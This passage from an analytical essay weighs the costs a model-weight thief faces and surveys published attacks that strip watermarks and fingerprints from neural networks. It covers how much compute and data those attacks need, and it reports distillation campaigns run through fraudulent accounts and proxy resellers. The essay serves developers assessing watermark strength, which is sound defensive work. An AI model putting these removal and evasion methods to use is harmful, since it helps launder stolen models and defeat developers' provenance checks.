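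- **Experiments.** The low column is for a thief who follows known methods and succeeds first time. The middle column starts from MiniMax's ratio, which implies $3.42 of other R&D compute for every dollar of final run, and counts half of it, because the rest pays for knowledge that weights don't carry. The half is a guess. The high column assigns all $5 billion of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024 to this one model.
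- **Staff.** The low column assumes a team that the thief pays anyway. The other two put staff at 26% and 33% of compute and staff combined, using the range without shares. Those percentages came from the cost of owning chips, so applying them to rented chips probably overstates the cost of staff.
- **Data.** All three figures are guesses, for lack of published prices.
- **Engineering.** The $10 million would pay 20 engineers $500,000 each for a year, which is also a guess.

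The high column is close to an upper limit. Epoch AI's central estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs in the period is only about $480 million, and the chip count, run length and rent are unlikely to have all been near the top of their ranges. Even the middle column could overstate what a thief would save today, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, a later and stronger model, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

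B is nearly 70 times larger in the high column than in the low one, but for many thieves the difference won't matter. Suppose a criminal group could earn $60 million from the model and would spend $15 million on hardware. It wouldn't pay even $120 million to train a replacement, so it saves $45 million in all three columns. A company that could earn billions saves the full B, so the developer has to decide which column best describes that company.

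## Pricing the alternatives: open-weight models and distillation

The estimates for GPT-4.5 assume that a thief without the weights would train an equal model. Most thieves could spend less by downloading an open-weight model, distilling a frontier model through its public interface, or buying access to one. A slightly worse model that costs almost nothing can be more profitable than one that matches GPT-4.5 but costs $200 million.

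With several replacements to choose from, the fallback is the best net value among them:

F = max(0, V₁ − B₁, V₂ − B₂, …)

Here V₁ is what the first replacement is worth to the thief and B₁ is what it costs. If replacement i comes out best, and is worth having at all, the thief's saving is

S = V − F = (V − V_i) + B_i.

For a thief, the cost of using an alternative to the stolen model is the value lost by settling for a weaker model plus the price of getting it. The retraining standard sets the lost value to zero and the price to the cost of training, which is right only if the thief's best alternative is to train a model.

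### Who would train a model instead?

There is no direct evidence of what thieves would have done without the stolen model, but the costs suggest that few would have trained their own. Even the low estimate for GPT-4.5 was $120 million, which nearly every criminal group and most companies could not afford, and they would also need a team able to do the work.

Companies that already train large models are a harder test of the claim. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, against 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, but if it is roughly right, Moonshot came close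 to GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computation. If a company like that failed to steal the frontier developer's weights, it would probably continue its own smaller runs and accept a slightly worse or later model rather than repeat the frontier developer's training run.

In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) assume that an attacker with as much data as the owner would simply train a model. But their stated goal is to make tampering with the watermark so hard that paying a reasonable licence fee is cheaper. In their tests, forcing a rival mark into a marked model and then restoring its accuracy took about ten times as much training as starting from scratch. If a licence costs less than training a model, a mark could meet their goal even if tampering took far less than ten times as much training.

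### Downloading an open-weight model

The weights of an open model are free, so B is the cost of adapting it. The computing can be very cheap. DeepSeek's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000 at the rental price it assumed. Engineers and data cost more. At the $500,000 per engineer assumed for GPT-4.5, $10 million would pay 20 engineers for a year. The user also needs hardware, but so does someone with stolen weights. People who use an open model within its licence don't need to hide that use from its owner.

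It is harder to estimate how much worse the open model is. Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag in months. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for noise, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as level with an older one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

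A lag measured this way shows how long ago the frontier was at the level of today's best open model, not how far that model trails today's best closed model, which is the one worth stealing. Epoch AI puts that gap at 8 ECI points on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar example from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In June the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

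A lag also measures only gaps that an open model has already closed, whereas a thief choosing today wants to know how long the current gap will last. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, draws this distinction and points out that only the length of past gaps is known so far.

The same post finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This is plausibly because open developers train more closely towards public tests, either on purpose or by failing to filter the questions out of their data. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the same pattern in a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Anthropic's Opus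 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, though it appeared only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

The longer lags are probably closer to the truth for a thief, though some errors exaggerate the lag. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can make an open model look worse than it is. But none of these comparisons can include closed models that developers have not released.

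Lags also differ between kinds of work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for the newer GLM-5.3.

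An open model's lag in months can't be converted directly into money, because the value of those months depends on the job. If a task needs only a certain level of skill and an open model has reached it, the open model is worth as much as the stolen one for that task. One commenter on the LessWrong post has access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes programs with a small open model because it forces closer supervision. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. For a thief selling that kind of service, V_alt may be close to V.

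### Distilling a frontier model

In 2019, Li and colleagues tested distillation on small classifiers, under the name "model extraction", and found that it had limited benefits and practical drawbacks. Small classifiers were cheap to train anyway, so distilling them saved little. Distilling a frontier model can save much more, and US developers of these models say that competitors now do it on a large scale.

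The most detailed account from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it linked the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, and that industry partners corroborated some of the links. It also says the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic hasn't published that data, and it has a commercial interest in the accusation.

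OpenAI sent a memo of complaint to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party the same month, as Mahmood notes in written testimony to the committee. In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported an April 2026 memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models.

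On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", and say it shortens development and reduces the cost of training a frontier model.

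None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Commerce Ministry did reply, calling the accusation baseless and distillation a common and neutral technique, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that US developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models.

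The answers themselves are cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens of output, the output would cost between $720,000 and $7.2 million at $45 per million tokens, which is ten times the price CAISI lists for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. Input tokens would add to the bill, especially in long programming sessions where each request repeats the earlier conversation. Flat-rate subscriptions would reduce it, and the agencies say that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

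The Next Web reports the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. If DeepSeek paid roughly list prices for a few billion tokens, the missing cost is perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, a small fraction of the reported figure. The data may be worth far more than DeepSeek paid for it, but B depends on what the distiller pays.

Most of the cost of a distilled replacement is in the model to be trained, the chips to train it on and staff who can choose the prompts and filter the answers. The six companies all train their own models, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies' summary gives an estimate of how good those models would have been without distillation. A thief with no such model could download an open one and use distillation to improve it, so distillation would add to the open-weight option rather than be a separate one. A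 distiller can also move on to each new model, whereas stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Distillation has its own risks for the thief. The developer may ban the thief's accounts, and the agencies advise developers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. A behavioural watermark can also carry over into the distilled model.

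DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all release open weights, so if the accusations are right, people who download their models already benefit from distillation without paying for it. Effective defences against distillation could widen the gap between open and closed models. That would make stolen weights more valuable, so watermarks would have to cost more to remove.

### Buying access

Someone who only wants to use a frontier model can pay for access, without adapting or hosting anything. If the developer sells that model, the quality is the same as with stolen weights, so only the price needs comparing.

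Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. A thief who needed twice as much hardware would spend 30 cents to do work that costs a paying customer a dollar, saving 70 cents. Suppose the thief also spends $10 million on engineers and loses $21 million by stripping the mark, as in the earlier example, and the model stays useful for a year. Even if the theft itself costs nothing, stealing the model saves money only if the thief would otherwise spend more than about $44 million on access that year.

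Open models are even cheaper to rent. AISI compared pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models in the pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are advertised prices, so the closed models' figures include their developers' profit and don't show what a thief would pay to run the same weights.

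Resellers serve buyers who can't get an account, including those in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access. The US agencies describe a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which get round regional restrictions and hide who is sending the requests. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixing distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic gives no prices for this resold access. A shared flat-rate subscription could make it cheaper than the official interface, but buyers shut out of the official service might pay more. They also face sudden bans, and the reseller can read whatever they send.

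Either kind of access is a poor substitute for the weights if someone wants to modify the model, resell it, or use it for something the developer would block. Developers can monitor requests and ban users, but not when someone runs the weights privately, whether they were stolen or openly released.

### The worked example with a cheap replacement

In the earlier example, the stolen model was worth $300 million and training an equal one cost $200 million. The table adds the other replacements. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

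| Replacement | Value | Cost | Net value | Thief's saving if this is the best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train an equal model | 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Buy access | 290 | 130 | 160 | 140 |
| Distil a frontier model | 280 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
| Adapt an open model | 260 | 10 | 250 | 50 |

The open model is the worst of the four but has the highest net value, so V_alt = 260, B = 10, F = 250 and S = 50. Suppose a better watermark raises the combined cost of removal and lost quality, R + ΔV, from $21 million to $61 million, and removal still ends all risk of getting caught. A stripped copy is then worth 300 − 61 = $239 million to the thief, who is better off downloading the open model, worth $250 million. The stripped copy would still be worth $139 million more than retraining. The old watermark still fails, because a copy stripped of it is worth $279 million, more than the open model.

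The cheap open model also makes it easier to deter a thief from running the marked model unchanged. If a thief who is caught loses $400 million, the chance of getting caught must be at least 50% when the alternative is training a model, but only 12.5% when the open model is available.

Under the retraining standard, a mark must cost four times as much to strip as is needed to deter this thief. A developer who applied the standard would reject the $61 million mark, and might accept damage to its own model to get a stronger one.

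However, this result depends on the open model being close to the stolen one. Suppose the $40 million difference in value comes from earning an extra $10 million a month with the stolen model during the four months open models take to catch up. If they take eight months instead, the open model is worth only $220 million, and adapting it leaves $210 million. Distilling leaves $220 million, so it becomes the best replacement, and stripping the mark pays again. The lag is four months on public tests and eight or more on private ones, a difference large enough to change whether stripping pays.

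When no close replacement exists, the retraining standard is no longer too strict. In the example, training becomes the best alternative again if the thief can neither distil nor rent an equivalent model and the open one is worth less than $110 million. This is most likely when the stolen model is unreleased, since outsiders can't query it. A sudden advance can also leave a thief without a close replacement for a while. AISI saw some of its largest recorded jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. A thief who wants that ability and can't train a model either may pay even more to strip the mark than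 retraining would cost.

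## Measuring removal cost in compute

The cost of stripping a mark, R, covers compute, data and labour. Compute is the easiest to compare between models, because the thief and the developer both use chip time. The removal ratio is the compute needed for removal divided by the compute used in the original training run. At a ratio of 0.1, the thief needs a tenth of the chip time the developer used for that run. Multiplying the ratio by the price of the run gives the compute part of R in dollars.

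For language models, the ratio is easy to estimate with a rule of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. If the thief fine-tunes every weight of a stolen model, the six and the number of weights cancel out:

removal ratio ≈ tokens used in removal ÷ tokens used in training.

### From rearranging weights to training a new model

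One example is Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²² operations. The table's fine-tuning row uses the 60 million tokens from a removal test in *OpenStamp* (2026). The 200 billion tokens in the transfer-learning row and the ten operations per weight are invented.

| Method | Work | Operations | Removal ratio |
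|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange, prune or round the weights | 10 operations per weight | 7 × 10¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹² |
| Fine-tune on 60 million tokens | 6 per weight per token | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.003% |
| Transfer learning: adapt another 7-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens | 8 per weight per token | 1.1 × 10²² | 13% |
| Distil into a fresh model on 2 trillion tokens | 8 per weight per token | 1.1 × 10²³ | 133% |

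Rearranging weights takes little compute because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. For instance, the neurons in a layer have no natural order, so anyone can shuffle them. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, used this to attack nine published white-box marks. They added "dummy" neurons whose effects cancel out, which changed the layers used in the owner's check without changing any outputs. A classifier with Uchida's mark scored 91.55% both before and after the attack. The attack requires no training or data, only some random numbers and a little arithmetic.

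Uchida's secret matrix has a fixed size, so the check can't run if the layer has extra neurons. Yan and colleagues gave the checks a repair step that discards the neurons that look least important, but in most cases the messages were still close to random, often after the attack had added fewer than 5% extra neurons. One of the nine schemes survived once its check could handle a layer of the wrong size.

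Owners can usually still recover the mark after this attack, because developers normally keep the original marked model and can compare the suspect with it to restore the order and scale of the weights. Without that comparison, even an owner who knew the attack and merged the dummy neurons couldn't read the marks, because the attack had also changed the scale of the weights. The attack doesn't change the model's behaviour, so any black-box mark survives it.

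Yan and colleagues judge removal attacks by how much utility the model loses and how much training, data and knowledge of the watermark the attack needs. Lost utility is the ΔV of the earlier rule, while training and data belong to R. Knowledge also counts toward R, because a thief who doesn't know the scheme has to work to identify it or try several methods until one succeeds. By these criteria, their own attack loses no utility and needs no training, data or knowledge of the watermark, while every older method has at least one of these drawbacks. They also assume that a thief will spend less compute on removal than retraining would take, which restates the retraining standard as a limit on the thief.

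Pruning deletes weights and quantization rounds them to fewer bits. Both take little more than a pass over the weights, as does averaging several marked copies, which *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) includes as a test of colluding users. The main drawback for the thief is lower model quality. According to Yan and colleagues, pruning enough weights to erase a white-box mark completely does unacceptable damage to the model. Repairing that damage requires fine-tuning, which takes far more compute than pruning.

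The compute needed for fine-tuning depends on how much data the thief uses and how many passes they make over it. Overwriting, a variant of fine-tuning, embeds a second mark with the owner's method, so it should take about as much compute as embedding the first. Lukas and colleagues found that embedding took 9–20% of training time on CIFAR-10 and at most about 1.6% on ImageNet. But the thief needs to know the owner's method, and Yan and colleagues note that overwriting often fails against newer schemes.

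Transfer learning, as a removal method, starts from a different model that never carried the mark and trains it on the stolen model's answers. The thief doesn't have to repeat the compute somebody else used to train the starting model. Full distillation trains a student from random weights. It takes six operations per weight to train the student and two to run the stolen model, which is why the last row of the table exceeds 100%. A student that learns from less text than the original did would need proportionally less compute.

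### The price of removing eleven image watermarks

Lukas and colleagues gave dollar costs for these methods in a paper presented at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their models were image classifiers small enough to train on one Nvidia P100, a chip from 2016, so the dollar figures are out of date. The paper is still useful because it measured many attacks on the same hardware and compared their running times with training time.

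They surveyed 29 removal methods and tested attacks on eleven watermarking schemes, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had used, but not its settings or the secret key. Both sides could choose from several settings. The researchers scored each scheme at the owner's best choice, assuming the attacker would respond with the best available attack, so a mark couldn't fail just because its owner had configured it badly. An attack counted as successful only if it lowered the model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

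Training an unmarked model from scratch took one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. Removing the watermark by transfer learning took about 40% of the training time for CIFAR-10 and 23 hours for ImageNet. At $0.43 per chip-hour, someone who stole the ImageNet model would pay about $10 to remove the watermark, compared with $43 to train a model from scratch, a removal ratio of 0.23.

The $10 attack removed nine of the eleven ImageNet marks. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, removed all eleven on both datasets. The best attacks cost less than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at most three on ImageNet. (One of the eleven schemes, DAWN, changes some answers while the owner is serving the model, so a thief who copies the weights never encounters it.)

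Removing most watermarks takes less than 0.23 times the compute needed for retraining. Attacks that directly modify the stolen weights defeated every scheme on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet, and they generally needed much less compute than training a substitute.

The 0.23 also depends on a model that Google had trained on another large image collection and published in 2017. The attack started from that model, and the $10 doesn't include what Google spent on it. Transfer learning needs only the stolen model's answers, not its weights, so anyone with access to a public service could do the same. The method is therefore a way to distil a replacement. Its cost also limits what removal is worth, because a thief won't pay more to clean the stolen copy than to distil an equally good clean one from it.

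Lukas and colleagues also varied how many unlabelled images the thief had, using the stolen model to label them. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a successful attack needed about 5,000 images with transfer learning and 20,000 when training from scratch. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000. Beyond 250,000 images, starting from a pretrained model no longer reduced the data needed for a given accuracy, though it still saved compute. Images from a different collection were a poor substitute. A thief with plenty of compute could therefore still fail for lack of suitable data.

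### Does cheap compute deter anyone?

Lukas and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume, as Adi and colleagues do, that a thief has limited computing power. They argue that the $10 price of computing is "almost insignificant" and unlikely to deter anyone.

The argument that removal costs too little to deter anyone is right for a model that costs $43 to train. Even at a removal ratio of 1, removing the mark would cost only $43. But the argument depends on the training cost, which is far higher for a frontier model. If the final run cost $390 million, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, removing the mark at a ratio of 0.23 would take about $90 million of computing. Few criminal groups could raise that much. A thief who saves only $50 million by stealing the model, because a good open model is available, wouldn't want to spend $90 million on removal. A company that would otherwise have trained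 the model itself would still save about $300 million on the final run alone.

The compute needed to remove a watermark from an expensive model can deter some thieves, but only if it is a substantial share of the compute used in the original training. Tests on language models so far suggest that removal often takes far less.

### Ordinary and adaptive tests on language models

An ordinary test applies changes that legitimate users make, such as fine-tuning a model on instructions or compressing it, and checks whether the mark survived. An adaptive test uses an attacker who knows how the scheme works, but not the secret key, and designs an attack specifically for that scheme. Papers often report both as "robustness", but the results can be very different for the same mark.

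In the comparison by Lukas and colleagues, Uchida's watermark survived every general-purpose method of modifying the weights. The researchers did remove it with a method they had designed around the averaging step in the watermark's check. On ImageNet, this method needed only five passes of fine-tuning, with access to a third of the training images.

Watermarks and fingerprints in language models have survived most tests of ordinary removal methods. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), further fine-tuning removed none of the three kinds of fingerprint tested. Merging the stolen model with another, which takes almost no compute, removed one kind of fingerprint from one model when the two models were weighted equally, but failed at other proportions. The paper's own attacks act while the model is running and don't change its weights. *EditMark*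 (2025) reports "considerable resilience" to fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

*LineageMark* (2026) put four white-box marks into OPT-1.3B, and all four survived five kinds of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They also survived random deletion of 40% of the weights, and more than 90% of each mark was still readable after the weights were rounded to four bits. The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a mark survives any fine-tuning that doesn't change the weights it is stored in. Three of the five methods train extra inputs to the model and freeze its original weights, and a fourth changes only the biases.

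The models in these tests are also small. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the largest about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

Adaptive tests are rarer, and their results are worse for owners. *MEraser* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method built to erase fingerprints. Against one version of instructional fingerprinting, fine-tuning on 100 examples left about 40% of the secret prompts working, 200 left about 14%, and 300 left none in any of the three models tested. The smallest number of examples tried removed a second kind of fingerprint. Instructional fingerprinting was one of the three kinds that ordinary fine-tuning had failed to remove in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*.

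This takes little computing. At 500 tokens each, 300 examples come to 150,000 tokens. For a 7-billion-weight model, one pass takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly 20 seconds on one H100 at 30% utilisation, and costs about a cent. Measured against Llama-2-7B's training, the removal ratio is less than one ten-millionth. It is far from certain that this ratio would hold for a model that cost $390 million to train, but if it did, removal would add about $30 to the thief's costs. For marks like these, Lukas and colleagues' conclusion that compute deters nobody may hold even for very expensive models.

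Some designers attack their own schemes. *VertMark* (2026) includes an attack on the way its mark links secret trigger words to replacements, and *EditMark* lists adaptive attacks alongside ordinary ones. That is better than testing only ordinary changes, but designers have little reason to keep attacking until their own mark breaks. In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend testing marks based on secret prompts against methods from backdoor repair, which removes hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model, and from "unlearning", which makes a model forget particular training material. Researchers in both fields have their own reasons to reduce the compute these methods need, so removing a mark may take less compute over time even if nobody is working on watermarks.

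### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Like Schechter's cost to break, R is the price of the cheapest method:

R = min(R₁, R₂, R₃, …)

A successful attack puts an upper bound on R, so if one method works for $10, R is at most $10. A failed attack doesn't put a lower bound on R, because it shows only that one method didn't work with particular settings and a particular amount of effort. Another method on the list might still work, and the list includes methods that nobody has thought of yet.

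Longer fine-tuning sometimes removes a mark that survives a short run. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) tests a mark called CamoMark on models from the Pythia, LLaMA and Qwen families. At the weaker of two mark strengths, the mark in Pythia survived one pass of fine-tuning on a different dataset but became undetectable with longer training. In LLaMA, it disappeared at three passes when one of the two marking datasets was used. In Qwen, it survived every fine-tuning run tested. At twice the strength, the mark survived in all the models through five passes, the longest training tried. Testing only one pass could have made the weaker mark in Pythia seem robust to fine-tuning, and the effect of a much longer run on the stronger mark is unknown.

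The removal test in *OpenStamp* has the same limitation. It simulates an attacker trying to remove a watermark from Llama-2-7B through ordinary further training on web text. The training stops at 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens, which is only 0.003% of the model's original training compute. To meet the retraining standard, a watermark that fully survived this test would still have to withstand more than 30,000 times as much compute, as well as every other removal method.

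The least compute known to remove a watermark can only fall as new attacks are found. In the image experiments, a thief could remove Uchida's mark by transfer learning with about a quarter of the compute needed for training. The attack designed around the mark's check reduced that to a few passes of fine-tuning, and Yan and colleagues later stopped the check from working with no training at all. Removal had required little compute from the start, but the earlier tests hadn't shown this. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound, and the existing proofs are too narrow to settle how much compute removal requires.

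A developer can therefore reject a mark after a single attack if R, the lost quality and any remaining risk of getting caught add up to less than the thief's saving. Accepting a mark always involves judgement about who has tried to remove it and how hard they tried. Fifty failed attempts to remove it by ordinary fine-tuning are weaker evidence than a few serious failed attempts by outsiders who know the scheme.

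Even the upper bound depends on how the owner checks for the mark. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers until their marks had faded, then retrained them on the original clean pictures without showing them the secret images again. The marks often came back, in some cases to 100%. Recovery worked best after gentle fine-tuning and with secret images unrelated to the classifier's normal subjects. It often failed when the secret images were ordinary pictures with text added. The researchers propose that mild fine-tuning leaves the weights close enough to their old values that retraining on the original data can return them to those values, which also restores the mark.

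In the experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image network, fine-tuning took about 43% as much computing as the original training, not counting the work of inserting the mark, and restoring the mark took another 60%. If the 60% figure held for a model whose final training run cost $390 million, restoring the mark would cost the owner about $230 million, though fewer passes might be enough. The owner would also need a service that lets customers fine-tune the suspect model, or a neutral party willing to retrain it.

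Failed attempts also count towards R. The $10 for transfer learning covered one run, so a thief who needed five would have spent more than the cost of training from scratch. At a removal ratio of 0.003%, a thief could make more than 30,000 attempts before spending that much.

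## Measuring removal cost in data

A thief who can remove a watermark with a few cents of computing may still lack the right data. Changing the weights enough to erase the watermark usually also damages the model's ordinary abilities, and the thief has to repair them by training on examples of the model's normal tasks. The model stays damaged if the examples are too few or of the wrong kind. Lukas and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, where transfer learning needed about a tenth of the training images to succeed.

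### Why a thief would be short of data

Early removal tests often gave the attacker as much data as the owner had. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *REFIT*, objected that someone with that much data could train a good model from scratch and would have little reason to risk stealing one. They therefore focused on attackers with far less data than the owner and measured how well removal works as the amount of data shrinks.

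The researchers marked image classifiers in four ways, one of which used Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures. Their attacker had enough computing power for fine-tuning but didn't know which scheme the owner had used. Across runs, the attacker had between 0% and 80% of the original labelled training pictures. The researchers counted a mark as removed when its match score fell to a level that ten unmarked models never exceeded.

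Two additions to ordinary fine-tuning reduced the need for labelled pictures. One slowed changes to the weights that matter most for the model's normal task. The other added unlabelled pictures from a different collection, which the stolen model then labelled. The table shows test accuracy for Adi's mark on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training pictures in 100 classes. The marked model scored 73.4%, and the last two columns give results for the best version tested.

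| Labelled pictures | Train from scratch | Train from scratch, with extra pictures labelled by the stolen model | Strip the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% | 66.8% |
| 10,000 | 56.7% | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| 15,000 | 62.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% |
| 20,000 | 65.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| 25,000 | 68.2% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| 40,000 | 71.7% | 73.0% | 74.0% |

The results support the argument about motive. A thief with 10,000 labelled pictures gets 14 more points of accuracy from the stolen model than from training from scratch, but a thief with 40,000 gets only two more.

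Unlabelled pictures could partly replace labelled ones. Chen and colleagues write that unlabelled pictures alone could bring a stripped model within one point of the original on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their results support this for some marks on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the smallest loss was 1.5 points, and the loss for Adi's mark was 6.6. Repair was also harder on a shrunken version of ImageNet, where an attacker with half the labelled pictures still lost about a point when removing Adi's mark.

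### Less data, more damage

*Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) cut the data the attacker needs to 0.6% of the training set in most tests, or 300 to 360 images, though the main results for Adi's watermark used 10.8%. The images came from the same source as the owner's data and had correct labels, which the attacker could add by hand or get from the stolen model. The method estimates what the secret pattern looks like, resets the neurons that respond to it, and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, it removed three kinds of watermark and lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

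In *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) thought it unrealistic to expect a thief to collect a large extra set of unlabelled pictures. Their method, WILD, uses only labelled pictures from the same kind of source as the owner's. With 20% of the training set, accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on handwritten digits. With 10%, WILD became unreliable. On CIFAR-10, one version left a sticker-like mark almost untouched, another removed about half of it, and a third removed it but lowered accuracy by five points.

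The lowest requirement comes from Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*. Their method reconstructs pictures resembling the secret ones from the stolen model itself and trains the model to forget them. They tested it on ten published black-box marks, and required the stripped model to keep at least 90% of its original accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they report these results:

- With 1,000 labelled pictures from the same source, 2% of the training set, it removed all ten marks.
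- With 2,000 unlabelled pictures from a different collection, it removed nine. (One of the nine kept 89.9% of its accuracy, just short of the requirement.)
- With no data at all, it removed the five marks that use the same answer for every secret picture, at a cost of up to 5.5 points. Some of the reconstructed pictures resemble normal ones closely enough to serve as repair data.

A thief with no data at all may therefore be able to get some from the stolen model. But the less data these methods use, the more accuracy they tend to lose. All four papers tested Adi's abstract pictures on CIFAR-10:

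| Method | Labelled pictures | Unlabelled pictures from elsewhere | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFIT | 10,000 | 100,000 | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| REFIT | None | 100,000 | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| WILD | 10,000 | None | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| Laundering | 5,400 | None | 91.9% | 84.7% |
| Neural Dehydration | 1,000 | None | 93.9% | 86.0% |
| Neural Dehydration | None | 2,000 | 93.9% | 80.4%, and the mark survived |

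The comparison is rough, because the papers used different networks and thresholds, and WILD's tests gave all the abstract pictures the same label. Still, saying that removing this mark takes "under 2% of the training data" would be misleading, since the thief also loses eight points of accuracy. The 90% rule allows such losses, whereas Lukas and colleagues permitted at most five points. Lu and colleagues relaxed the limit because their attacker has so little data.

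Harder tasks also seem to need more data. On CIFAR-100, Neural Dehydration left Adi's mark with a score of 60 and Le Merrer and colleagues' mark with 55. A mark counts as removed if its score is under 50.

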